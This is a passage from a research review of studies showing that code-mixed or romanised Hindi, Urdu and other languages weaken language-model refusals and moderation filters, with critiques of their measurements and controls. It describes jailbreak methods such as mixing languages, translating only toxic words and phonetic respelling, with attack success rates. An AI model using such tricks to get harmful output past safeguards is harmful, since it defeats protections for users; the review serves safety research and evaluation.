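The theory is Carol Myers-Scotton's Matrix Language Frame model of 1993, in which words from the embedded language can enter a sentence only at certain points. Banerjee and colleagues always used the local language as the matrix and English as the embedded language, in a ratio of 60 to 40. A harmless sentence with that ratio would be:

> Weekend pe hum office ke friends ke saath movie dekhenge.

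The sentence means "At the weekend we'll watch a film with friends from the office", and four of its ten words are English. The other nine matrix languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

The paper doesn't name the program or model that produced the mixed sentences, and it reports no check of them by native speakers. The printed examples vary in quality. In one Hindi request, 12 of the 20 words are Hindi, exactly 60%. In a Bengali one, only 7 of 16 are Bengali, and "our" has turned into *amar*, "my". The example for Japanese culture contains no Japanese:

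> Japanese culture mein tourism ke leke kya concerns commonly raise hote hain?

This is a Hindi question with English words about the concerns people commonly raise about tourism in Japanese culture. The paper mentions Japanese-English sentences elsewhere, so the example may be a mistake, but it makes the Japanese results harder to trust.

The requests come from *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same people. For the general set, that team took questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and had a language model without safety training write offensive questions based on them. The team then filtered the results using GPT-4, a toxicity score and student annotators. Each of the 74 questions in the test set has a version for each of eleven cultures, with an opening such as "Specifically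 in Bengali culture", which makes 74 × 11 = 814 requests. The 74 requests about United States culture cannot be mixed with English, because English is that culture's language. Banerjee and colleagues give the size of their general set as 814, but their results cover ten cultures and so presumably 740 requests.

The second set has about 30 requests per culture, 300 in all, on locally sensitive matters such as caste in Hindi-speaking regions or religious marginalisation in Arabic-speaking ones.

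Most of the published examples in both sets are loaded questions that assume immigrants, women or an ethnic group are to blame for something. A model fails by accepting the premise and elaborating on it. The attack success rate therefore mainly measures how often a model endorses a prejudice, and it is weak evidence on whether mixing languages would help someone obtain instructions for a crime. Anyanwu and colleagues found that in Nigerian Pidgin, harmful responses increased for stereotypes but not for harmful instructions.

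### Results for three small models

Banerjee and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Phi model with 4 billion parameters. They call the Phi model "phi-4B", which is easy to confuse with Phi-4, a larger model. The table gives attack success rates for unmixed English requests and for mixed ones.

| Model and test set | Hindi: unmixed / mixed | Average of ten languages: unmixed / mixed |
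|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B, general | 5.41 / 74.15% | 9.19 / 67.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 39.19 / 65.25% | 27.84 / 49.08% |
| Mistral 7B, general | 18.92 / 73.10% | 18.24 / 72.07% |
| Phi 4B, culture-specific | 45.00 / 72.20% | 36.63 / 68.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, culture-specific | 80.00 / 93.14% | 74.79 / 84.08% |
| Mistral 7B, culture-specific | 75.00 / 86.26% | 74.16 / 84.66% |

The paper's body text and table give slightly different figures for the general set. In the text, Phi's average rises from 9.46% to 69.08%, Mistral's by 56.17 points and Llama's by 22.57. In the table, Mistral's rises by 53.83 points and Llama's by 21.24. The table is the better source because its averages match its rows.

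On the general requests, the increase varies widely between languages. Llama's rate rises by less than 6 points in Spanish and Portuguese, but by 47 in Russian and 41 in German. Banerjee and colleagues' table gives little support to a link between the size of the increase and a language's distance from English, although they write that distant languages such as Arabic, Bengali and Japanese show some of the most dramatic changes. Phi's largest rise is in German, a close relative of English, where the rate goes from 8% to 84%. Mistral's largest is in Portuguese (8% to 77%), while Llama's rate in Arabic rises by only 10 points.

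On the culture-specific requests, Llama and Mistral already gave harmful responses to about three quarters of the unmixed versions, which left little room for an increase. Mixing languages raised their rates by 9 and 10 percentage points. Phi's average rate nearly doubled, but its rate in Portuguese stayed at 58%. Some of these sets are very small. The percentages for unmixed requests are consistent with sets of about 40 requests for Hindi, 26 for Bengali and perhaps as few as 11 for Russian.

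*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises the study as a rise from about 9% to about 69%, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The 9% and 69% figures are for Phi, the model with the largest increase. The rates above 90% are for Llama on culture-specific requests, and its unmixed rates in those two languages were already 77% and 80%. The paper adds that the failures also occur in mixed text that users wrote naturally, but gives no figures for this.

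### Problems with the comparison

The increase is measured against unmixed rates that Banerjee and colleagues almost certainly reused from *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, since all 60 match the rates in that study to two decimal places. In the earlier study, GPT-4 and the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged each response, and four experts settled disagreements between them. GPT-4 was instructed to label a response as not harmful if unsure. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o alone judged the responses. The mixed and unmixed responses therefore seem to have been judged differently, which may explain some of the increase.

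The unmixed rates on the general set also look too low. The earlier team chose the 74 questions per culture because a majority of its nine models had answered them harmfully. If at least five of the nine models answered each question harmfully, the average rate of harmful answers must be at least 56%, but the reported average is about 27%. Perhaps the models answered differently on a second run, but rates of 9% or 18% are still surprising for questions chosen this way.

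On the general set, every unmixed rate corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 74, but only one of the 30 mixed rates does. Phi's unmixed rate in Hindi, 5.41%, is 4 of 74, while its mixed rate, 74.15%, falls between 54 of 74 (72.97%) and 55 of 74 (74.32%). Averaging over repeated runs or over several mixed versions of each request could produce such numbers, but the paper describes neither.

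Banerjee and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on a sample of responses to requests that mixed English with Hindi or Bengali. Native speakers labelled the same responses as harmful, non-harmful or ambiguous, and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for Hindi and 0.79 for Bengali). GPT-4o disagreed with their consensus on 16.7% of the Hindi responses and 20.0% of the Bengali ones. These percentages would fit a sample of 60 responses per language.

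The paper doesn't report which way GPT-4o erred. In the worst case, every disagreement was a harmless response that it labelled harmful. In that case, if the error rates applied to all three models, correcting for them would lower Mistral's mixed rate on general requests to about 56% in Hindi and 44% in Bengali, still far above its unmixed rates of 19% and 20%. Phi's increase would also remain large, but Llama's would shrink from 26 points to 9 in Hindi and disappear in Bengali. Errors of this size could therefore explain much of Llama's increase in these two languages, but not the increases for Phi and Mistral.

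### Attribution scores and saliency drift

To explain the failures, Banerjee and colleagues looked at individual words. An attribution score estimates how much a word in the request influences the model's output. They used a method called integrated gradients, from Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan. A gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. The method averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as blank text, to the actual request:

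attribution = (actual input − neutral input) × average gradient along the path

A word's score is the sum of the products for all the numbers that represent it. Banerjee and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

The main example is a question to Mistral that blames immigrants for damage. The model declined the English version but accepted the accusation in the mixed one. "Destruction" scored 0.92 in English, while its Hindi counterpart *nuksan* ("damage") scored only 0.33. The score for "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41, although the word stayed in English. The neutral word "sites" hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. The paper matches words a little loosely, since its text assigns an English score of 0.79 to "waste" but its table assigns it to "deface".

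Raw scores from different requests are hard to compare, so Banerjee and colleagues ranked the words in each request by score and took the inverse of the rank:

RI(w; x) = 1 ÷ (rank of word w in request x)

The saliency drift of a word is the difference between the two versions:

ΔRI(w) = RI(w; English request) − RI(w′; mixed request)

where w′ is the word that corresponds to w in the mixed request. If a word has the highest score in English and the fourth highest in the mixed request, its drift is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A positive value means that the word has lost importance. A fall of three places from fourth to seventh gives only 1/4 − 1/7 = 0.11, so the measure depends mostly on the few words at the top. Banerjee and colleagues intend it to be independent of the length of the request, but a longer request has more words competing for the top ranks.

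They then compared three groups of requests. In the first, the English version got a harmless response and the mixed version a harmful one. In the second, both responses were harmful, and in the third, neither was. Requests that got a harmless response only when mixed were too rare to analyse. For Mistral in Hindi, the published rates imply that roughly 54% of the general requests belong to the first group, 19% to the second and 27% to the third. Insulting words such as "parasites" and "disgusting" dropped considerably in rank in the first group and changed little in the other two. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model fails to decline mixed requests because it no longer recognises the harmful words in them. Their evidence is mainly word clouds, in which larger words have lost more importance, and they don't report average drifts for the three groups.

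The pattern is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't establish the cause. An attribution score measures a word's influence on a particular output, and in the first group the two outputs differ in kind. The model refuses or replies neutrally to the English version but goes along with the question in the mixed one. An insult may well influence a refusal, which is a reaction to it, more than an answer that elaborates on the rest of the question. In that case, the insult's drop in rank would result from the model's failure to refuse. The other two groups can't distinguish between these explanations because their outputs are of the same kind in both versions, so both explanations predict stable scores.

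A fairer comparison would calculate the scores for one fixed output, such as a standard refusal, after both versions of the request. A stronger test would be to change the model's activations, for instance along its refusal direction (a direction along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ), and check whether the model starts to refuse again. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee take a step towards such a test with a repair that detects the drift and restores the importance of the harmful words, which they report recovers about 80% of the safety lost to mixing. This is better evidence than the word clouds that the drift plays a causal role, though they don't explain in their summary how they measured the recovery or whether the repaired models also refused more harmless requests.

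Harmful words might also lose rank for reasons unrelated to harm. *Neither Here Nor There* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) applied an importance score from Banerjee and colleagues to ordinary Hindi-English text. It studied encoders, which represent text for tasks such as classification but do not write answers. In every encoder, English words scored much higher than Hindi ones. If the same is true of chat models, translating any word into Hindi would tend to lower its rank. That could explain the drop for *nuksan*, but not for "immigrants", which stayed in English. Comparing the drift of harmful words with that of neutral words translated into the same language would show how much of the drift is specific to harm.

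*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) explains failures in languages with less training text differently. It argues that models understand harmful requests in these languages, but that this understanding does not activate the internal pathways that lead to a refusal. If so, a model could recognize the insult and still answer. The argument is about whole languages rather than mixed sentences, but it fits the first hypothesis about code-mixing, that safety training does not cover mixed text.

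### Translating only some of the words

If a request gets through because the model overlooks the harmful words, translating just those words should be enough. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by starting from the English question and estimating how much each word contributed to its toxicity:

contribution of a word = toxicity of the question − toxicity of the question without the word

They suggest Perspective API, which Song and colleagues used, for the toxicity scores. They translated one to six of the words with the largest contributions, left the rest in English and asked the model for a code-mixed answer. The table shows Mistral's results in the two languages for which the paper gives figures, alongside the unmixed rates.

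| Request | Bengali | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely in English | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Most toxic word translated | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Two most toxic words translated | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Fully mixed | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Translating further words made little difference. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that translating highly toxic words does not harm safety, and they see it as a possible basis for a defence. That conclusion is plausible for Bengali, where the rates stay close to the unmixed baseline. If the test used all 74 Bengali requests, the difference between 0.20 and 0.28 is only six requests. In Spanish, though, translating a single word raised the rate from 0.19 to 0.51, which is a fall only when compared with the rate for fully mixed requests.

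Saliency drift does not easily explain the Bengali result. The most toxic word was no longer in English, yet the model gave almost as few harmful responses as before. The explanation could still hold if a foreign word in an otherwise English sentence stands out and keeps its importance, but the paper reports no attribution scores for these requests, so this is a guess.

In a second version of the test, Banerjee and colleagues translated milder words, those between the 20th and 60th percentiles of toxicity. Mistral's average rate was 0.64 to 0.65 whether they translated one word or five, compared with 0.72 for fully mixed requests. They infer that the context of the toxic words matters more than the words themselves, and that the model fails to detect harmful intent when that context is garbled. But it's hard to see how one mild foreign word could garble an English sentence enough to raise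 the rate from 0.18 to 0.64.

The instruction to give a code-mixed answer may have caused much of this jump. The experiment lacks the obvious control, which is to ask the original English question with the same instruction. When Song and colleagues ran this control with other models, the instruction alone drew harmful responses from GPT-3.5 but none from GPT-4o. The main experiment may have the same problem, because Banerjee and colleagues describe the responses to fully mixed requests as code-mixed too, whereas the instructions for the general set in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* required an answer in English.

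If the instruction raised the rate in both versions of the test, something must have lowered it again when the toxic words were translated, possibly the translations themselves. In the published Bengali example, "psychopaths" became *pagol*, a common word for a mad person, which made the accusation milder and the question less harmful. Mistral's answer explained the word as "mad or insane persons" before continuing. Milder questions could lower the rate of harmful answers regardless of the model's attention to particular words. When the translation was a rarer word, the model may not have understood the accusation at all.

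Later researchers have studied the same question with cleaner designs. *Minionese* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one and translates only the words that differ between them. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) switches which part of the request is in the other language.

### Misunderstandings and missing controls

GPT-4o labeled each response either harmful or not harmful. A refusal, a polite correction of the premise and an answer to a different question all count as not harmful. The study therefore gives no refusal rate and doesn't show how many mixed requests the models misunderstood. Another paper, Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, reports that a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, gave confused responses to around 30% of code-mixed harmful requests. Misunderstandings that the judge counts as not harmful would make a model look safer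 than it is, so they can't explain the increase that Banerjee and colleagues found.

Some misunderstandings may count as harmful. The published example with a mild Bengali word used *bhoy*, "fear". Mistral took it for something connected with *bhajan*, a devotional song, and invented religious gatherings at which the people in question intimidate their victims. The answer is both offensive and a misreading, so a judge with two labels must either count it as a safety failure or ignore the offence.

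*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of scorer can affect results. For requests translated into low-resource languages, the success rate across three models was 96.0% with a keyword scorer, 62.7% with a fine-tuned scoring model and 2.7% with a third method. Of 50 responses reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. GPT-4o is probably a better judge than a list of keywords, but a response that repeats a prejudiced question in another language could still look like an endorsement.

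Harmless questions in the same mixed style would have helped with several of these problems. If a model gave sensible answers to mixed questions about a culture's food or festivals, poor comprehension would be unlikely to explain its failures on the harmful ones. If GPT-4o labelled some of those harmless answers as culturally disrespectful, researchers could subtract the false alarms. They could build such a set with native speakers, as Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues did in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency*. That paper pairs factual questions in eleven Indian languages with code-mixed versions, and native speakers verified both.

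The choice of models also limits the finding. All three have 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models were safer within each family that Yoo and colleagues tested, and Llama, the largest of the three here, had the smallest increase on the general set. The rates for Phi and Mistral are no basis for estimating how a large commercial model, let alone a current one, would respond to a Hindi-English question.

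Finally, the study compares mixed requests only with English ones, not with requests entirely in Hindi, so it can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of using Hindi at all. This matters because Yoo and colleagues found that mixing added little compared with requests entirely in Javanese. The Hindi and Bengali examples that Banerjee and colleagues print are also romanised, which changes the script as well as the language. A model may have had far less safety training in romanised Hindi than in Devanagari, in which case the spelling could account for part of an increase they attribute to mixing.

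## Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters

Hindi and Urdu speakers often type in Latin letters, and each person spells a little differently. A language model therefore has to work out which word an unfamiliar spelling stands for, as well as handle the mixture of languages. Researchers have tested models on romanised harmful requests, as in the earlier experiments, and on romanised messages from people who are ill or in distress, where the danger is that a model overlooks someone who needs help.

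### How a tokeniser splits romanised words

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pairs that occur most often in a large sample of text. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while the tokeniser splits rarer words into shorter pieces.

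The Hindi word for "necessary", ज़रूरी, may appear in Latin letters as *zaroori*, *zaruri* or *jaruri*. A tokeniser might split *zaroori* into *zar*, *oo* and *ri*, but *jaruri* into *jar*, which is also an English word, and *uri*. The model has to learn that both sequences mean "necessary". *Bollyrics* (2020), a paper on generating Hindi song lyrics, counts 64 ways to write the three-word sentence *ye jaruri hai*, "it is necessary", because six places in the sentence have two possible spellings each (2⁶ = 64). Some romanised words are also spelled like English words, such as *main*, which means "I".

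*Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) traces the variation to several habits. Writers mark long vowels in different ways, spell by ear (*zindabad* or *jindabad*, "long live"), stretch words for emphasis and drop vowels. Even English loanwords are spelled in different ways. For *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020), researchers asked native speakers how they would write words in Latin letters, and the answers for "temple" included one phonetic spelling and three standard ones. According to *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025), models have had no large, well-organised collection of such spellings to learn from.

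Whether romanised text takes more tokens than text in the native script depends on the tokeniser. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared the two for 12 South Asian languages. With cl100k_base, GPT-4's tokeniser, the romanised version needed 25% to 53% as many tokens, because that tokeniser handles Indian scripts poorly. The tokeniser in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which was built for Indian languages, needs more tokens for romanised Hindi (2.73 per word) than for Hindi in Devanagari (1.65), though the romanised sample follows a fixed scheme that few people use when they type. Token count alone is therefore unlikely to explain a safety failure. It may matter more whether similar tokens appeared in the model's safety training.

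### Harmful requests in romanised Hindi

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, compared three versions of 460 harmful requests: one in English, one mixing English with romanised Hindi, and one that also used nonstandard spellings. The requests cover 23 categories from three existing test sets. Aswal and Jaiswal first reworded every request to be less direct, and this rewording is common to all three versions, so even the English one is not a plain request. The figures below come from an early 2026 revision of the paper.

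They sent each request to four models at six settings of randomness and averaged the results. GPT-4o mini, also one of the models under test, judged whether each response was harmful. It separately judged whether the response was relevant to the original request:

relevance rate = relevant responses ÷ (relevant + irrelevant responses)

The relevance rate excludes refusals, so it roughly measures how well a model understood the requests it did not refuse. The table gives the results without a jailbreak template.

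| Model | Attack success: English / mixed / respelled | Relevance: English / mixed / respelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.10 / 0.24 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 / 0.34 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.89 / 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 / 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.74 |

Code-mixing raised attack success by a statistically significant amount for all four models, though only slightly for Mistral. The nonstandard spellings raised it further only for GPT-4o mini and Llama. Attack success fell for Gemma and Mistral, as did the relevance of their answers, which suggests that these two models could no longer interpret many of the requests. More than a third of Gemma's answers to the respelled prompts were irrelevant, so some of its "successes" must be harmful text unrelated to the request.

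The relevance rates for ordinary mixed text, all at least 0.89, are the most useful result for explaining the effect because they show that the models usually understood the requests they failed to refuse. Aswal and Jaiswal also turned the same reworded requests into mixtures of up to ten languages, following the method of Yoo and colleagues. Attack success for these was 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, 0.31 for Llama, 0.35 for Gemma and 0.52 for Mistral, with relevance between 0.34 and 0.56. Mixing romanised Hindi and English therefore succeeded at least as often as mixing ten languages on every model, and much more often on Gemma and Mistral, while confusing the models far less. This supports the hypothesis that safety training does not cover mixed text. However, the ten-language requests were machine-translated, which may have made them harder to understand.

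Code-mixing added little to the effect of jailbreak templates. With any of the four templates, GPT-4o mini and Llama gave harmful responses to at most 22% of the mixed requests, a lower rate than without a template. These models have evidently learned to refuse well-known templates whether or not the text is mixed. Gemma and Mistral gave harmful responses to at least 79% of requests with templates in all three versions, including English.

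To check the judge, volunteers labelled 1,380 of GPT-4o mini's responses to English requests and 1,380 of Gemma's responses to respelled requests. Their scores agreed well with the judge's (intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.80). The check did not cover responses to mixed requests with ordinary spelling. The study also has no version entirely in Hindi, in either script, a weakness it shares with the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues.

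The four models are small and now old. Aswal and Jaiswal also tested image generators. Both kinds of mixed text raised the attack success rate on one of them, Nano Banana Pro, which Google based on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused fewer mixed requests than English ones, but a separate filter blocked more of them, and without a jailbreak template the overall attack success rate fell.

OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks text for harmful content separately from the chat model, flagged about 61% of the English requests but only 7.39% of the respelled ones (34 of 460). Aswal and Jaiswal give no figure for mixed requests with ordinary spelling, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from Hindi and how much from the spelling.

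A filter that blocks unusual text would not solve the problem. Aswal and Jaiswal measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. Harmful respelled requests averaged 420 and harmless ones in the same style averaged 440, compared with 23 for harmful and 26 for harmless requests in English. A cut-off low enough to block the harmful requests would also block ordinary people who type this way.

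### Is the tokeniser to blame?

Aswal and Jaiswal attribute the failures to the tokeniser, which they say splits an unusually spelled harmful word into individually harmless pieces, so the word no longer triggers a refusal. They support this with attribution scores. Unlike Banerjee and colleagues, they calculated the scores for a refusal in all three versions. In Llama 3, the harmful words had high scores in English and in ordinary mixed text, but low ones after respelling.

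Aswal and Jaiswal's choice of requests limits what their analysis can explain. They analysed only requests that succeeded at most a third of the time in ordinary mixed text and at least half the time when respelled. They therefore left out many of the requests needed to explain why Llama's rate rose from 0.06 to 0.34 before any respelling. In their published example, the respelled version also contains more Hindi words than the mixed one, so the two differ in more than spelling.

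Their next experiment points to a stage of processing after tokenisation. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in English, then applied them to respelled requests. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance, at the input. It rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17 of Llama's 32 layers and fell back to about 50% from layer 24. By the middle layers, the model seems to have combined the tokens and represented the requests much as it represents English ones. This pattern would not appear if the tokeniser had destroyed the meaning. However, the harmless requests came from a general collection of instructions, so the probes may partly have detected differences in topic.

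Aswal and Jaiswal then trained only the layers after the 17th so that the model's output for a respelled request matched its output for the English version. On 521 automatically respelled requests, attack success fell from 0.46 to 0.22, while relevance fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. Because the tokeniser had not changed, this suggests that the main fault is in how the later layers connect meaning to refusal, though the way the tokeniser splits respelled words may still trigger the problem. The main results include no test of whether the repaired model refuses more harmless messages.

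### Signs of distress in Roman Urdu

Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise messages about not wanting to live when they are written in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters). People who send such messages are not trying to get past any safeguard. The Roman Urdu Adversarial Benchmark that Jamil and Rafi built contains 400 short messages, 100 each for passive suicidal ideation (thoughts of not wanting to live, without a plan), psychological distress, threats, and coercion or manipulation. Each message appears in English, in Roman Urdu mixed with some English, and entirely in Roman Urdu. Three bilingual speakers reviewed all the sentences.

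Seven models had to say, YES or NO, whether a message contained a safety risk. A refusal to process the message counted as a correct detection, and an empty or unclear answer counted as a miss. The table gives each model's recall, the share of risky messages it flagged, for English, mixed text and pure Roman Urdu, in that order.

| Model | All four categories | Passive suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|
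| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 / 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 / 0.47 / 0.57 | 0.96 / 0.81 / 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 / 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.96 / 0.62 / 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.69 / 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.81 / 0.30 / 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 / 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.91 / 0.59 / 0.77 |

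In Jamil and Rafi's results, GPT-4o mini's recall rises from 0.72 in English to 0.76 in mixed text and 0.80 in pure Roman Urdu. GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Grok also score slightly higher in pure Roman Urdu than in English. These results contradict the paper's statement that across all models "recall is consistently highest for English inputs". Only Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 show a clear overall decline by the paper's criterion, which requires that the confidence intervals not overlap.

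The finding is much stronger for passive suicidal ideation. All seven models missed more of these messages in mixed text than in English, and the difference is clear for every model except GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 81 of the 100 messages in English and 30 in the mixed version. Because the categories are equal in size, recall across the other three can be calculated from the table. Between English and mixed text, it falls from 0.26 to 0.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.55 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 0.03 for GPT-4o, and it holds steady or rises for the other four models. Most of the overall decline in mixed text therefore comes from passive suicidal ideation, the category in which a missed message could matter most.

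The benchmark also compares mixed text with text entirely in the local language, which the Hindi experiments did not. Every model recognised suicidal ideation less often in mixed text than in pure Roman Urdu, by 7 to 23 points. This is surprising, since the mixed versions contain familiar English words and should be easier to understand. One possible reason is that casual English words may make a sentence sound less serious. In the published example, the mixed version uses the English word "wait" where the pure version uses the Urdu *intezaar*. Jamil and Rafi didn't test this explanation.

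Answering a YES-or-NO question also differs from holding a real conversation. A model that answers NO might still reply kindly and suggest that the person talk to someone, while a model that answers YES might respond badly.

### Why a test needs harmless messages

Every message in the Roman Urdu benchmark is supposed to be risky, so a model that answered YES to everything would score a perfect 1.00. A model that flags 80 of 100 risky messages would score 0.80 whether it also flags 5 of 100 harmless messages or 70, though flagging 70 would make it nearly useless as a detector. GPT-4o mini's rise from 0.72 to 0.80 could therefore mean that it detects risk better in Roman Urdu, or that it is more inclined to answer YES to any Roman Urdu message. Jamil and Rafi acknowledge that they can't calculate precision, the share of flagged messages that are risky, and leave this for future work.

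Some of the benchmark's messages look harmless. The published example of coercion is a report that someone presents disagreement as unnecessary drama, which many people would not see as a safety risk. A low score in these categories may therefore show good judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5's result for suicidal ideation is harder to dismiss. In English, the model flagged 81% of the suicidal ideation messages but only about 26% of the others, so it wasn't flagging messages indiscriminately.

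*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results can change when the messages are harmless. It used 3,153 real WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to a health organisation in India. Most were in one of five Indian languages or Nepali, and 702 of the 860 Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Models classified each message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information. The table gives the average results of the four best models.

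| Correct label → model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency → emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency → non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency → insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency → non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency → emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency → insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

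The models recognised 66.8% of emergencies in native script and 65.4% in Latin letters, so a test with only emergencies would have found almost no effect. Romanisation mostly added errors on non-emergencies, where false alarms and labels of "insufficient information" both nearly doubled. The most dangerous error, treating an emergency as routine, was less common in romanised text. Khullar and colleagues estimate that romanisation could cause nearly 2 million extra errors among the 41 million people the organisation has reached. That figure counts a needless request for more detail the same as a missed emergency, and no such system was in use with these patients.

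The romanised and native-script messages came from different people, so Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 English health questions into both scripts. The models again did worse on the romanised versions, scoring an average of 5.4 points lower on weighted F1, a combined measure of accuracy.

They then looked for the cause by having GPT-5.1 read the written reasoning of another model, Qwen3 32B, and judge whether it had understood each romanised question. Qwen3 had understood the question in 92% of its errors on the translated Hindi questions, but in only 31% of its errors on the Telugu ones. On the real messages, the figures were 73% for Hindi and 26% for Telugu. Both explanations for safety failures in mixed text may therefore be right, for different languages. A model that knows romanised Hindi well can understand a message and still handle it wrongly, while in romanised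 Telugu it more often fails to understand the message.

Converting romanised messages back into their native script recovered most of the lost accuracy. But when GPT-4o had to convert every romanised message and reason about it before choosing a label, it recognised only 51.7% of the emergencies, down from 64.3%. It recognised 69.3% when it took this extra step only for messages it had first labelled "insufficient information".

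### Hateful and toxic posts

Latin letters do not always make detection worse. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in the model's own English translation. Depending on the model, between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed. Labels changed least often for posts in Roman Urdu and in mixed Roman Urdu and English, and more often for posts in Urdu script. Kara-Isitt and colleagues think this may be because romanised Urdu shares more tokens with English, but they call the result suggestive because each kind of romanised text comes from a single collection of posts. Stable labels can also be wrong, since a model that labelled every post normal would never change a label. Open insults may be easier to recognise in any spelling than the indirect expressions of distress in Jamil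 and Rafi's benchmark.

In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report worse results for romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil mixed with English. One of their benchmark's seven tasks is to label texts as toxic or non-toxic, and most of the 19 models scored below 50% on that task. They conclude that models trained on English safety data struggle to detect harm in code-mixed text. Unlike the Roman Urdu benchmark, theirs includes harmless texts, in equal proportion to the toxic ones.

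The appendix undermines this conclusion by stating that only the instruction, label and explanation were code-mixed, not the toxic text. But one of the paper's examples shows a code-mixed insult, so it's unclear what text the models were given. The low scores are also suspicious, because random guessing between two equally common labels gives 50%. The scoring accepts only an exact match with the correct label, so a model that recognised the harm but refused to answer, or worded its answer differently, would be marked wrong.

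The data may also contain errors. Three models, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, have identical average accuracy in every condition and identical rates of replying in English, so at least two of these sets of results are probably copies. Das and colleagues may be right that models detect toxic text less well when it is romanised and mixed, but their toxicity results are too unreliable to show it.

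## Switching language only at the harmful words

Banerjee and colleagues tried translating only the most toxic words of a request, but they also told the model to answer in mixed text, which made the results hard to interpret. In July 2026, Chigozirim Ifebi, Brent Kong and Ayushi Mehrotra of the California Institute of Technology presented *Minionese*, which tests the same idea without that instruction. It covers 18 languages, compares mixing with full translation, and looks in the models' internal activations for the reason they stop refusing.

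### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Ifebi and colleagues started with 385 requests from AdvBench, the English test set that Yong and colleagues used. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless twin by replacing the harmful phrases, and human reviewers checked that sentence structure and length had stayed the same. One twin asks for a letter encouraging peace and support toward a group. To mix languages, a program finds the stretch of words that differs between a request and its twin, translates the words in it and leaves the rest in English. With Spanish, this twin would look roughly like this:

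> Write a letter alentando paz y apoyo hacia a specific group or individual.

The harmful request has the same English words around different Spanish ones. English is therefore always the matrix language, whereas Banerjee and colleagues always inserted English words into another language. The language also switches at the harmful words, which is not necessarily where a bilingual person would switch. In the Japanese version of this request, the verb comes before its objects, as in English, although Japanese puts verbs after their objects.

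The languages fall into four tiers according to how much training text exists for them.

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

Besides mixing, the benchmark has full translation, transliteration (a full translation converted to another script) and "translationese", a request translated into the language, back into English and into the language again. Google Translate did all the translating. With the twins, this makes

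385 × 2 × 4 × 18 = 55,440 prompts

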